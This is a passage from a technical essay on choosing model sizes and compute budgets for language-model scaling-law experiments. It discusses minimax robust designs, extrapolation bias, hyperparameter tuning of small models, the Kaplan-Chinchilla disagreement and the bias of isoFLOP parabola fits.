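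Huber recognised that a minimax method might be too pessimistic. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* quotes him asking whether such a method "safeguards only against some very unlikely contingency".

### Finite grids and the tuning constant

Allowing only a finite list of settings can avoid the infinite worst case. Ker-Chau Li did this in 1984 with a limit on ψ at each point, and Zhide Fang and Wiens did it in 2000 with Huber's average-square limit. A finite list suits model size fairly well because developers often choose among a fixed set of widths and depths. But the target region must also consist of the listed settings, so the method does not account for the curve between them.

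Wiens's version minimises

(1 − ν) × variance + ν × worst squared bias,

where ν is a tuning constant between 0 and 1. At ν = 0 only noise matters and the runs go to the two ends. At ν = 1 only bias matters and every setting gets an equal share. In between, an algorithm adds one run at a time at the setting that reduces the total most, and then rounds the shares to whole numbers of runs.

*Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* works through a straight line on 40 equally spaced settings. On this grid, runs at the two ends have a worst bias W of 20 instead of infinity, compared with 1 for equal shares. The 20 is half the number of settings, so 400 settings would give 200, because a finer grid leaves room for narrower spikes. With 40 settings, the two ends beat equal shares only if r is below about 0.03.

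The tuning constant is also easy to misread because it depends on the total of ψ² rather than its average, so it changes with the length of the interval or the number of settings. Daemi (2012), in *Minimax Design for Approximate Straight Line Regression*, obtains the x² density at ν = 25/187 on an interval of length 1, whereas Wiens obtains it at ν = 25/106 on an interval of length 2. Both values of ν correspond to r = 0.15.

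On a grid of M settings, r = ν/[M(1 − ν)]. In the 40-point example, r is only 0.01, although ν = 0.28 may look like a moderate concern about bias. Experimenters often set ν = 0.5 to give bias and variance equal weight, but on the same grid this means r = 0.025. The ten-run FineWeb example has r = 0.54, so it would need ν = 0.96. A developer should therefore estimate r from the curvature and noise in an earlier ladder, then convert it to ν.

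In *Robustness of Design*, Wiens noticed that robust designs often resemble the design that is best for noise alone, but with its repeated runs spread into clusters of nearby points, and recommended this spreading as a simple way to make a design robust. For a straight line, the clusters sit near the two ends. This works when r is small, as in Wiens's grid examples, but for a ladder over several orders of magnitude, r is large and even spacing is better.

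Rounding the design to whole numbers of runs causes another difficulty for developers. A common rounding method guarantees that adding a run to the plan never reduces the number of runs at any existing setting. Because the method is unstable and can greatly increase the error, Wiens advises against it unless the experimenter needs that guarantee. A developer who adds to a ladder after training some of its models does need it, since they can't recover the compute already used.

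### Choosing the points at random

Another approach keeps the continuous interval but places the runs at random. Waite and Woods (2020), in *Minimax efficient random experimental design strategies with application to model-robust design*, proved that for any fixed set of points and any limit, a deviation in Huber's class can push the error above that limit with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. They then showed that shifting the whole set of points by one random amount makes the largest expected error finite, because the shifted points will usually miss a narrow spike in the deviation.

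The guarantee holds only if the true curve is fixed independently of the random choice of points. If the curve could change after the developer picked the points, randomness would give no protection. This assumption is easy to accept for a loss curve.

Waite and Woods tested the method on an experiment with 12 runs and three variables, fitting a quadratic formula. The limit on the root mean squared error was 34% higher than for the best fixed design when the formula is exactly right, but the fixed design's error has no limit once deviations are possible. If the formula is correct, the random designs are less precise, typically with about 70% of the fixed design's efficiency.

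Jittering, one of two related methods Wiens tried, draws each run from a small interval around one of the quantiles of Huber's density. W is 2 if the intervals together cover half the region and 10 if they cover a tenth. In simulations with ten runs, drawing all ten from the combined intervals sometimes left gaps, and drawing exactly one from each interval worked better.

Runs can be clustered without using Huber's density. For a straight line, a clustered design draws half the runs from the outer quarter of the region on each side, with more of them near the ends. On the scale of the earlier table, this gives a V of 1.47 and a W of 2.67. Tightening the clusters until the runs are almost at the ends lowers V to 1.33 but raises W to 319. Using the wider clusters therefore increases variance by 10% and removes more than 99% of the worst squared bias, a result that Wiens called "both startling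 and encouraging".

Even so, a simpler method does better in this case: divide the region into ten equal parts and draw one run at random from each. At r = 0.5, this gives a V + rW of about 2.5, compared with about 2.71 for the jittered design and 2.80 for the clusters. A developer can do this at no extra cost by dividing the range of log compute into equal bins and choosing a random budget within each.

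Random placement also changes the argument for even spacing if the developer uses a weighted fit. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* argues that bias dominates Box and Draper's results because they use ordinary least squares, which finds the best line for the places where the runs are. Weighting each run by 1/p(x) corrects for uneven placement, so the fit approaches the best line for the whole region. When η is at least as large as σ, the best density for a weighted straight line is (1 + 3x²)/4, which is four times as high at the ends as in the centre. This is almost the same as Huber's density at r = 0.5, but with weighting it remains the best choice however large the deviation. The result holds for large numbers of runs, and many ladders have too few for random gaps to average out.

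### Setting a limit on bias instead

A developer may find it easier to state how much bias is tolerable than to choose ν. In December 2025, Wiens proved in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* that limiting the bias and choosing ν lead to the same designs. Every minimax design has the smallest variance of any design whose worst bias is no larger, and the smallest worst bias of any design whose variance is no larger. Conversely, for any achievable limit on one of these errors, a minimax design with a suitable ν minimizes the other.

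For the first half of the proof, suppose some other design had less variance than the minimax design and no more bias. Its weighted total would then be lower, which is impossible because the minimax design has the lowest total.

In the three-design comparison, a developer who can accept a W of 1.8 therefore can't get V below 1.56, and insisting on W = 1 raises that minimum to 2. These variances are 17% and 50% higher than with runs at the two ends. *Restricted minimax robust designs for misspecified regression models* similarly interprets the tuning constant in terms of how much efficiency an experimenter will give up for robustness. Using the theorem still requires an estimate of η, because W is measured in units of η². If the curve deviates from a line by twice as much as the developer expects, the squared bias is four times as large.

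### Huber's loss function and robust fitting

In 1964 Huber introduced M-estimation, a family of fitting methods that addresses a different problem. *Model-Robust Designs for Quantile Regression* (2014) explains that M-estimation protects against outliers in the response. Least squares gives a very large residual (the gap between a measurement and the fitted curve) a very large influence on the fit. Huber's loss function, which belongs to the M-estimation family, squares small residuals but grows only in proportion to large ones, so it caps the influence of any single run. Researchers often fit scaling laws with this loss function, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for the Chinchilla form.

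Suppose a training fault makes the loss of one of ten runs 5% too high. The average height of the fitted line then rises by 0.5% under least squares, but by only about 0.06% under Huber's loss with a threshold of 0.5%.

Hu and Wiens (April 2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, found that a developer who plans to fit with an M-estimator essentially doesn't need a different design. With many runs and small deviations, the bias caused by a wrong formula is the same for every M-estimator they considered, including least squares. Only the variance changes, which slightly alters the appropriate ν. With normally distributed noise, ν changes by at most about 0.11. They compared designs at the two most different values of ν, 0.44 and 0.56, for ten runs on a grid of 20 settings. After rounding to whole runs, the designs for a straight line were identical.

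Hu and Wiens also allowed for noise that is correlated between runs, or larger in some runs than others. The designs for independent noise remain minimax within broad limits on the size of these effects. This is useful for ladders because models trained on the same data in the same order may share some of their random error.

The biases are equal, so Huber's loss gives no protection against a wrong formula. The loss limits the influence of outliers, which are single runs out of line with the others. When the formula has the wrong shape, many runs deviate from it in a consistent pattern, and none of them is faulty.

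When the deviation is large compared with the noise, a robust fit can do worse than least squares. Hu and Wiens's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes deviations shrink as the number of runs grows. Suppose a developer fits a line to noise-free data from the parabola βx², with three equal groups of runs at −0.71, 0 and 0.71. Least squares puts the line at a height of β/3, which is the best possible. With Huber's loss and a threshold far below β, the line passes almost exactly through the two outer groups, at a height of β/2, and the fit treats the middle group as outliers. The average squared bias rises by 31%. The middle runs were the only evidence that the line was the wrong formula, so a developer should look at the pattern of residuals before dismissing any runs as outliers.

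## Straight-line extrapolation beyond the largest run

Neither Box and Draper's design nor Huber's straight-line design applies directly to forecasting a large training run, because the target lies above the largest run the developer can afford beforehand. All the measurements are below the target, so the forecast depends on how the curve behaves at scales where nobody has measured it.

The calculations below are original unless attributed to a source. Here, n is the number of runs and N is the number of parameters.

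### Extrapolation weights

Suppose a developer measures log loss at two scales, a and b, and extends the line through them to a target t, where a < b < t. The forecast is a weighted sum of the two measurements:

forecast = w_a y_a + w_b y_b, where w_a = −(t − b)/(b − a) and w_b = (t − a)/(b − a).

These multipliers, called the extrapolation weights, add up to 1, and the weight on the smaller model is negative. So if the smaller model's measured loss is too high, the line is too steep and the forecast is too low.

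For the bias, suppose that the true response contains a term βx². The line through the curve at a and b misses this term at the target by

βt² − β[(a + b)t − ab] = β(t − a)(t − b).

A loss curve that flattens has a positive β, so the straight line predicts too low a loss.

For the variance, let n_a and n_b be the numbers of runs at the two scales. Noise adds σ²(w_a²/n_a + w_b²/n_b) to the squared error. With n runs in total, this is smallest when the developer divides them in proportion to the absolute weights, which gives

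variance = (σ²/n)(|w_a| + |w_b|)².

As in the earlier ladder, let x = (log₁₀C − 20)/2, so budgets of 10^18, 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2. The reachable region ends at 10^22 and the target is 10^24. As before, α² = nβ²/σ². The last column of the table shows how far each line misses the FineWeb curve when there is no noise.

| Runs at (FLOP) | Weights | Squared error in units of σ²/n | Bias error on the FineWeb curve |
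|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 and 10^22 | −0.5 and 1.5 | 4 + 9α² | −13% |
| 10^20 and 10^22 | −1 and 2 | 9 + 4α² | −7% |
| 10^18 and 10^20 | −2 and 3 | 25 + 36α² | −28% |

Moving the lower run from 10^18 to 10^20 more than doubles the variance and cuts the squared bias by more than half. The two designs are equally good at α = 1. With more curvature than that, or more runs, the developer should use the narrower spacing and measure closer to the target.

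Box and Draper's inward spacing does badly here. Placing two equal groups of runs at ±0.58 gives a total error of 13 + 13.4α², which is higher than the widest pair's for every value of α. Those positions give the best average fit between −1 and 1, which is no longer what the developer cares about.

For the FineWeb curve with 12 runs and 0.5% noise, α is about 43, so the choice of design depends mainly on bias. α would fall to 1 only if each step in x covered a factor of about 2 in compute instead of 100. The noise-only design is therefore reasonable for forecasting performance at twice the compute, but not at 100 times the compute.

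Even the better pair predicts a loss of 1.82 at 10^24 FLOP, which is impossible because it is below the FineWeb floor of 1.84. The true value is 1.96.

Subtracting a floor before taking logarithms removes most of this bias. If the developer knew the floor E exactly, 12 runs at the two ends would give an unbiased forecast with a noise error of about 0.12% of the loss. If they guessed E too low by 0.05, the forecast from the two ends would be 0.9% too low, compared with 13% for the line through log loss. The theory of straight-line extrapolation is still useful, but the remaining curvature comes from the error in E.

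### Dividing a compute budget between small and large runs

The previous comparison ignores the difference in cost between small and large runs. Let c_i be the cost of a run at scale i and B the total budget. Minimising the sum of w_i²σ²/n_i for a fixed total cost gives

n_i proportional to |w_i|/√c_i, and variance = (σ²/B)(Σ|w_i|√c_i)².

In units of 10^18 FLOP, the three run sizes are 1, 100 and 10,000. The sum in the second formula is 150.5 for the widest pair, 210 for the upper pair and 32 for the lower pair (10^18 and 10^20). Variance is proportional to the square of this sum, so it is about 22 times as large for the widest pair as for the lower pair, and about 43 times as large for the upper pair.

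Placing runs at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP gives twice the bias of the widest pair, 10^18 and 10^22. A budget just over 10^22 FLOP covers either one run at 10^22 and 33 at 10^18, or 94 runs at 10^20 and 627 at 10^18. On the FineWeb curve, the narrower pair would reduce the error from noise from 0.75% to 0.16% but increase the error from bias from 13% to 28%. It would be the better choice only if β were below about 0.0014, and the FineWeb value is 44 times that.

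This calculation allows fractions of a run. With a budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the formula gives about half a run at 10^22, which the developer can't do. They would have to make the largest run smaller, which changes the weights and the bias. At slightly higher budgets the formula gives a single large run, so the developer could not estimate the noise at the scale with the largest weight.

The calculation also assumes that repeats have independent errors, but repeats at one scale usually have the same learning rate, batch size and network shape. A poor learning rate then raises the loss of every repeat, and averaging them does not remove the error. If this shared error has standard deviation τ at each scale, it adds τ²(w_a² + w_b²) to the squared error of the forecast, however many repeats the developer makes. With τ at 1%, the shared error alone gives a forecast error of 1.6% for the widest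 pair, 2.2% for the upper pair and 3.6% for the cheap pair.

An error that affects every scale equally does less harm. The weights add up to 1, so an unusually difficult test set that raises every measured loss by 1% also raises the forecast by 1%.

### Designs for a polynomial of known degree

Paul Hoel and A. Levine solved the noise-only version of this problem in 1964 for a polynomial of any known degree. For a line and a target at t, their design puts a share (t − 1)/(2t) of the runs at −1 and the rest at 1, according to *Robust designs for one-point extrapolation* (Wiens and Xu, 2008). A target at 2 therefore calls for a quarter of the runs at 10^18 and three quarters at 10^22, the same split as the extrapolation weights give.

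For a parabola, the design uses three settings, −1, 0 and 1. With the target at 2, the shares are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7.

The variance of the forecast is (σ²/n)T(t)², where T is the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree as the fitted formula. The first three are t, 2t² − 1 and 4t³ − 3t. Among polynomials of a given degree that stay between −1 and 1 over the measured range, the Chebyshev polynomial grows fastest outside it. Hoel and Levine put the runs where this polynomial equals 1 or −1, which minimizes the sum of the absolute weights.

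At t = 2 the three polynomials equal 2, 7 and 26, so the variances are 4, 49 and 676 in units of σ²/n. Each additional polynomial degree multiplies the variance by at least 12. A parabola has no bias from a quadratic term. Despite its extra variance, it is therefore better than the best line in the table once α exceeds about 3.2.

A parabola fitted to the FineWeb curve shows the limits of this remedy. Its forecast for 10^24 FLOP is 4.9% too high, closer than either line from the table that reaches 10^22. However, the parabola reaches its lowest point at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and then rises, so it predicts that more training compute would make the model worse beyond that point. The parabola omits a cubic term whose coefficient is small, but the extrapolation multiplies that coefficient by 6.

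A developer may want forecasts over the whole range from the smallest run to the target. In *A Problem in Minimax Variance Polynomial Extrapolation*, Levine studied when the single-target design also minimizes the largest variance over that range. For a line, it does when t is at least 2. In the example, t is exactly 2, and the variance is 4σ²/n at both 10^18 and 10^24 FLOP.

Dette and Wong (1996), in *Robust optimal extrapolation designs*, found that overestimating the degree of the polynomial loses 40–50% of the design's efficiency when the target is far from the data. For example, if a developer chooses runs to suit a parabola and then fits a line that turns out to be correct, the variance at t = 2 is 7 instead of 4, a 43% loss of efficiency. Underestimating the degree can be much worse, because the bias grows with the missing coefficient and has no upper limit.

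Dette and Wong proposed other criteria that gave more efficient designs with a good chance of telling polynomials of different degrees apart. For distant targets, their designs match the best designs for identifying the degree. Dette and Huang, in *Convex optimal designs for compound polynomial extrapolation*, instead combined the best designs for two possible degrees, one twice the other.

### Limits on the curve beyond the data

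Any set of measurements is consistent with a curve that follows the fitted line up to the largest run and then bends sharply before the target. More runs inside the reachable region can't rule out such a bend. Every extrapolation design therefore needs an assumption about the curve beyond the data, and where the runs should go depends on that assumption.

Hoel and Levine made the strongest assumption, that the same polynomial holds everywhere. Draper and Agnes Herzberg weakened it slightly in 1973. According to Wiens's *Bias Constrained Minimax Robust Designs for Misspecified Regression Models*, they extended Box and Draper's method to a single target outside a spherical region, fitting a first-order formula while allowing for second-order terms.

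Huber's 1975 paper also contains an extrapolation design. It assumes a limit on the size of a derivative of the true function, whereas his straight-line design assumes a limit on the average squared deviation. Huang and Studden (1988), in *Model robust extrapolation designs*, studied the same extrapolation problem for data on either a half-line or the interval from −1 to 1. They corrected an error in Huber's proof but agreed with the result. Their limit applies to the derivative of order h + 1 over the whole range from the target through the data, and the design has h + 1 settings.

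With h = 1, the limit is on the second derivative and the design has two settings. If the second derivative is at most 2β in absolute value, the line through the curve's values at a and b is off by at most β(t − a)(t − b) at the target t. The two-run errors in the first table are therefore worst cases for every curve in this class, not just for parabolas.

The upper run should always be at the top of the reachable region, since moving it up reduces both noise and bias. Let s be the distance from there down to the lower run. For a target at 2, the error is

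(σ²/n)[(1 + 2/s)² + α²(1 + s)²],

which is smallest when α² = 2(s + 2)/[s³(1 + s)]. The lower run belongs at 10^18 FLOP if α is below 0.58, at about 10^19.2 if α is 1, at 10^20 if α is 1.7 and at 10^21 if α is 5.2. At FineWeb's α of 43, it moves up to about 10^21.7, within a factor of two of the upper run. The developer is then measuring the slope at the top of the ladder. Doing so with 12 runs would leave a bias error of 3.5% and an error from noise of 2.4%, but it would take nearly a tenth of the compute of the target run.

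Wiens gives an extreme example of this kind of design. Researchers had 235 animals, could give doses of a carcinogen from 1 to 500, and wanted to estimate the response at 0.5 with a cubic formula. A minimum-variance design assigned 63, 125, 35 and 12 animals to four doses. The Huber-Huang-Studden design, after rounding, gave 232 animals the lowest dose, two the second, one the third and none the highest. With only three doses, the researchers could not have fitted a cubic, which has four constants. Fang and Wiens computed designs on a finite list of doses, and these spread the animals into clusters instead.

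Fang and Wiens used Huber's average-square limit for deviations inside the data range and added a separate limit for the target region. Wiens and Xu did the same for a single target. In their class, the average-square limit is η_S within the data range, and the deviation at the target can't exceed η_T. The worst bias is the sum of two parts:

- the displacement of the fitted line at the target, caused by deviations within the data range;
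- η_T itself.

Under the worst curve, both parts push the forecast error in the same direction. The developer can reduce the first part by spreading out the runs, and eliminate it by spacing them perfectly evenly. No design can reduce the second part. Without a value for η_T, the worst case is infinite for every design.

Wiens and Xu compared designs for fitting a straight line and extrapolating it to 1.5, which would be 10^23 FLOP on this ladder. They also allowed the noise to differ between settings. The table shows their results for one balance of noise and deviation, with the two limits on the deviation set equal.

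| Design | Variance if the line is correct | Worst total error |
|---|---|---|
| Hoel-Levine, two ends only | 2.25 | Infinite |
| Wiens-Xu, ordinary least squares | 4.71 | 9.27 |
| Even spacing | 7.75 | 12.12 |

If the line is correct, the robust design has about twice the variance of the Hoel-Levine design. It is better than even spacing in both columns. Wiens and Xu describe it roughly as the minimum-variance design with its two groups of runs spread over wider regions and more runs on the side nearer the target.

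They also compared designs with a finite number of runs, measuring bias by the square root of the sum of squared weights, with one weight per distinct setting. The same factor multiplies errors shared by repeats. For ten runs, it is 1.28 for the Hoel-Levine design, 0.81 for even spacing and 0.66 for their own design. With twenty runs, it falls to 0.48 for their design but stays at 1.28 for Hoel-Levine, because the extra runs all repeat the same two settings. If each model size has its own tuning error, a developer should therefore use extra compute for new sizes before repeating old ones.

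A weighted fit can remove the displacement even when the runs are not evenly spaced, and Wiens derives the best density of runs for such a fit in *Bias Constrained Minimax Robust Designs for Misspecified Regression Models*. For a straight line with equal noise at every run and a target at x = 2, the density is proportional to |1 + 6x|. About two thirds of the runs are above 10^19.7 FLOP, most of them near the top of the range, and very few are close to 10^19.7. The variance is 9.5, compared with 13 for an unweighted fit to evenly spaced runs and 4 for the Hoel-Levine design. The method also extends to a range of targets, and *Robust prediction and extrapolation designs for misspecified generalized linear regression models* (Wiens and Xu, 2008) covers such ranges for nonlinear formulas.

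The derivative limit and the separate limits lead to opposite choices of runs for a smooth loss curve. If a derivative limit connects the data to the target, measuring closer to the target reduces the bias. With separate limits, the curve near the top of the ladder gives no information about the curve at the target, so the runs are chosen mainly to fit the best line over the whole data range. For a parabola and a target at 2, that line misses by 3.67β, compared with 3β for a line through runs at the two ends and 2β for a line through the upper pair.

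Setting η_T equal to η_S, as Wiens and Xu did in their examples, is also optimistic for this kind of curve. If the true response is a parabola, its deviation at 1.5 is about 4.5 times η_S. A more realistic η_T would not fix the design, however. The two parts of the bias add before squaring, so a larger η_T makes the displacement matter more and pushes the runs towards even spacing.

A derivative limit seems closer to what developers believe about pretraining loss. The separate limits make more sense if developers fear errors at particular model sizes, from causes such as poor tuning, or a change of behaviour above the largest run. In either case, the noise-only design is a poor choice for long extrapolation. Wiens quotes the statistician Jerald Lawless, who wrote in 1984 that "a slight degree of model inadequacy quickly wipes out advantages" of minimum-variance designs.

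### How small the smallest models can be

Very small models take little compute to train and widen the range of model sizes, so they reduce the error from noise. They also increase the bias if they don't follow the same law as larger ones. An earlier survey found scaling laws unreliable when they were based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether poor tuning was the reason in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

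They trained models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu and fitted the Chinchilla form to the results. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions during the research, and kept a model with 268 million for the final test. Because training tokens increased in proportion to parameters, the test model took about 64 times the compute of the largest model used for fitting.

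At each size they searched at random over seven hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. They made 826 to 934 attempts at each of the four smallest sizes. They fitted the law only to the lowest loss found for each combination of size and token count.

To measure the effect of tuning, they repeated the fit with fewer hyperparameter combinations at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. They obtained an accurate law only with 256. With their full set of runs, the typical error in loss at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character.

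Other choices mattered less. Reducing the learning rate at the end of training lowered the squared error on the test model by 98%, and tuning separately for each token count halved it, but a recognisable law was present without either. Forcing the size and data exponents to be equal gave inconsistent results.

Small models are harder to tune because good configurations are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions in which changing the hyperparameters noticeably affects the loss. This effective number of hyperparameters fell towards one as models grew.

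The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, determines how fast a random search improves. Ignoring random noise, the gap to the best achievable loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of configurations. A gap that takes 100 configurations to reach when γ is 2 takes about 14 when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3.

Thorough tuning reduces the compute that the ladder saves. Since compute grows with the square of model size, trying 256 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes takes about as much compute as five runs at 268 million parameters. That would be wasteful for a single forecast at that size, but it is only about a third of the compute of one run at a billion parameters. A thoroughly tuned ladder therefore saves compute only when the target is much larger than any model in this experiment.

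#### Errors at the ends of the ladder

Lourie and colleagues derived the extrapolation weights for a straight line fitted to any number of scales. For K scales with mean position ū, the weight of scale j is

h_j = 1/K + (t − ū)(u_j − ū)/S,

where u_j is its position on a logarithmic axis and S is the sum of squared distances from ū. The weights are largest at the ends of the ladder, so errors there do the most damage. An error at the centre changes the forecast by only 1/K of its size.

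The formula can be applied to their own ladder, but only as a rough guide, because it describes a straight line and they fitted a three-term law.

| Target size | Weight at 4M | 8M | 17M | 34M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 million | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 268 million | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla's size) | −3.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |

Poor tuning always raises a model's loss. Small models are the hardest to tune, so equal tuning effort at every size leaves the largest errors in the smallest models, which have negative weight in the forecast. The fitted line is then too steep and the forecast is too optimistic. Repeating the same configurations with new seeds would not correct this.

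Lourie and colleagues combined the weights with the search formula to work out how a developer should divide a tuning budget. The best number of configurations at scale j is proportional to

(|h_j|/(γ_j c_j))^(γ_j/(γ_j + 2)),

apart from a factor that depends on the total budget, where c_j is the cost of one run. This resembles the earlier rule for repeats, but the exponent differs because tuning searches for the lowest loss whereas repeats average out noise. In their example, there are four scales, each run costs four times as much as one at the scale below, and the target is one step above the ladder. The largest scale gets about 20% fewer configurations than the second largest but about three times the compute. They have not yet tested this plan in an experiment.

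In the same example, the second-smallest scale has a weight of zero, so the formula allocates nothing to it, and the plan keeps a single run there. This makes sense only if the line is correct. A developer who is unsure of that should also tune the middle runs properly, since they can reveal curvature.

#### What good tuning does not fix

Good tuning revealed the scaling law at small scales but did not make long extrapolation reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws agreed well near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their estimates of the floor E varied widely. At small scales the loss is far above the floor, so the runs contain little information about it.

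This uncertainty affected their use of small models to decide where to put normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Pre-norm puts these layers before each main block of computation, and post-norm puts them after it. Pre-norm had the better scaling law over the sizes they trained.

Which arrangement looked better beyond those sizes depended on the formula. The fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually appeared better when each arrangement had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both shared one. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune at every stage and partly because they trusted the laws most near the data. This local evidence may be enough to choose between two designs, but a developer who needs to predict the loss of a model thousands of times larger must still estimate the floor.

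The experiment supports starting a ladder at a few million parameters when the developer can run hundreds of configurations at each size and wants to extrapolate to models about ten times larger. It used one dataset and one family of models, and its largest model was about 260 times smaller than Chinchilla.

### The Kaplan-Chinchilla disagreement

The best-known case of bias from small models concerned how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens, rather than the loss itself. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow roughly as C^0.5.

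These exponents are the slopes of straight lines on logarithmic axes, so the gap between the two rules widens the further they are extrapolated. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues' rule calls for a model 155 times larger, trained on 6 times as many tokens. The equal-rate rule increases both 32-fold. Developers who followed the earlier rule trained large models on too little data, which is why Chinchilla outperformed the much larger Gopher.

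In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to differences in method. According to Lourie and colleagues, these differences included whether to count embeddings as parameters, how long to warm up the learning rate, and whether to tune hyperparameters separately at each scale. All three affect small models most.

During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate rises to its full value. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one. At a fixed budget, larger models train on fewer tokens, so a long warm-up hurts their results more. This makes the best model size at small budgets look smaller than it should. The effect shrinks as budgets grow, so the best size appears to increase too quickly with budget.

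Embeddings can have a similar effect. An embedding layer converts tokens into lists of numbers, and an unembedding layer converts the model's output into a score for each possible token. The size of these layers depends on the vocabulary and the width of the network, so they grow more slowly than the rest of the model. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of the parameter count.

Lourie and colleagues' ladder shows how large this effect can be. Their parameter counts include the unembedding layer but not the embedding layer. The following figures come from their published widths, vocabulary and parameter counts.

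| Parameters counted | In the unembedding layer | Share of the count | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 million | 3.23 million | 93% | 0.23 million |
| 32.4 million | 19.4 million | 60% | 13.0 million |
| 270 million | 51.7 million | 19% | 218 million |

From the first row to the second, the full count grows 9-fold, but the count without the unembedding layer grows 56-fold. If the best full count grows exactly as C^0.5, a researcher who left out the unembedding layer would measure an exponent of about 0.9 between the first two rows and 0.67 between the last two. The exponent would approach 0.5 only for much larger models. On logarithmic axes the relationship is a curve, and a straight line fitted to the small models is too steep.

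Lourie and colleagues nevertheless found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. This is compatible with Porian and colleagues' explanation because the two groups tested different things. Lourie and colleagues measured how well each law predicted loss. Near the best split of compute between model size and training tokens, loss changes little when a developer trains a somewhat larger model on fewer tokens. Two laws can therefore predict almost the same loss at a given budget but imply very different best model sizes. To find the best size, a developer needs to train models of several sizes with the same compute.

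## Parabolas fitted to runs of equal compute

An equal-compute curve, or isoFLOP curve, plots loss against model size at one fixed compute budget. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing the budget C and the model size N also fixes the number of training tokens D. A model that is too small for its budget can't make full use of its many tokens, and one that is too large trains on too few. The curve is therefore U-shaped, with the best model size at the bottom.

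Hoffmann and colleagues used such curves in the second of their three methods for dividing compute. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained enough model sizes at each to show a clear minimum in loss. They fitted a parabola in log N to each curve, took its lowest point as the best size, and then fitted a straight line to log best size against log budget. The best size grew as C^0.49 and the best token count as C^0.51. Their third method, which fits the Chinchilla form to all the runs at once, gave exponents of 0.46 and 0.54.

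The parabola method has become one of the most common ways to fit a scaling law. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users. The method's first step is close to Box and Draper's setting, because the parabola's lowest point lies among the runs and the parabola is known to be only an approximation. The last step still carries the risks of extrapolating a straight line, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature in the relationship between compute budget and best model size.

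### How far the lowest point moves

The derivation below is original, as are the calculations that follow unless they are attributed to a source.

Let N* be the true best size at some budget, and let u = ln(N/N*), so that u is zero at the optimum. Let P and Q be the size and data terms of the Chinchilla form at that point. Along an equal-compute curve, D falls as N rises, so

L = E + Pe^(−αu) + Qe^(βu).

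The slope is zero at the optimum, which means that αP = βQ. Calling this common value g and expanding the exponentials gives

L = constant + ½g(α + β)[u² − (α − β)u³/3 + …].

If α = β, the cubic term vanishes and the curve is symmetric. If α > β, the loss rises faster towards small models than towards large ones, and a parabola cannot reproduce this asymmetry.

Suppose the runs are evenly spaced from u = −w to u = w. Over that range, the straight line closest to u³ is (3w²/5)u, so the least-squares fit turns the cubic term into a slope. The fitted expression inside the brackets is u² − (α − β)w²u/5 plus a constant, and its lowest point is at

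u = (α − β)w²/10.

With the original Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the parabola overestimates the best size by about 3% on a grid that reaches tenfold in each direction, and by about 14% on a hundredfold grid. These figures depend on a small difference between two uncertain exponents. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis of the same runs by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated the exponents at about 0.348 and 0.366. With those values, the parabola underestimates the best size by about 1% and 4% on the same two grids.

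The formula for the shift contains neither g nor the budget, so if every grid has the same width and is centred on the optimum, each estimate of N* is wrong by the same factor. This moves the line of log N* against log C up or down without changing its slope, so the growth exponent is still correct.

If the shift in ln N* changes with budget as c₀ + c₁ ln C, the estimated exponent is too high by c₁. This can happen even with perfectly centred grids, because their width may vary with budget. Small runs take little compute, so a developer might vary model size a hundredfold each way at 10^17 FLOP but only tenfold at 10^21. With the original exponents and a grid that narrows steadily between those budgets, the estimated growth exponent would fall from 0.452 to about 0.441.

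### Czech and colleagues' simulations

Czech and colleagues tested the method on noise-free losses calculated from known formulas. They used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, with 15 model sizes at each, and forecast the best token count at 10^24 FLOP. The parabolas recovered the right answer almost exactly when the exponents were equal and the grids were centred. When the exponents were unequal, the parabolas still gave the right growth exponent but underestimated the token count.

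The project page, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, gives the errors for each grid. The table compares them with the approximation above, but with 1/10 replaced by 0.114, which is the correct value for 15 evenly spaced runs that include both ends of the grid.

| Grid reaches, each way | α = 0.34, β = 0.28: approximation | Simulation | α = 0.465, β = 0.155: approximation | Simulation |
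|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | −0.3% | −0.3% | −1.7% | −1.7% |
| 4× | −1.3% | −1.3% | −6.5% | −6.5% |
| 8× | −2.9% | −2.9% | −14.1% | −13.9% |
| 16× | −5.1% | −5.1% | −23.7% | −23.1% |

The cubic term therefore accounts for nearly all of the bias. For the widest grid with Chinchilla exponents, the token count is 5.1% too low. Czech and colleagues also quote an error of 4.1% for this case, which is the relative change in the intercept of the fitted line.

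#### Grids in the wrong place

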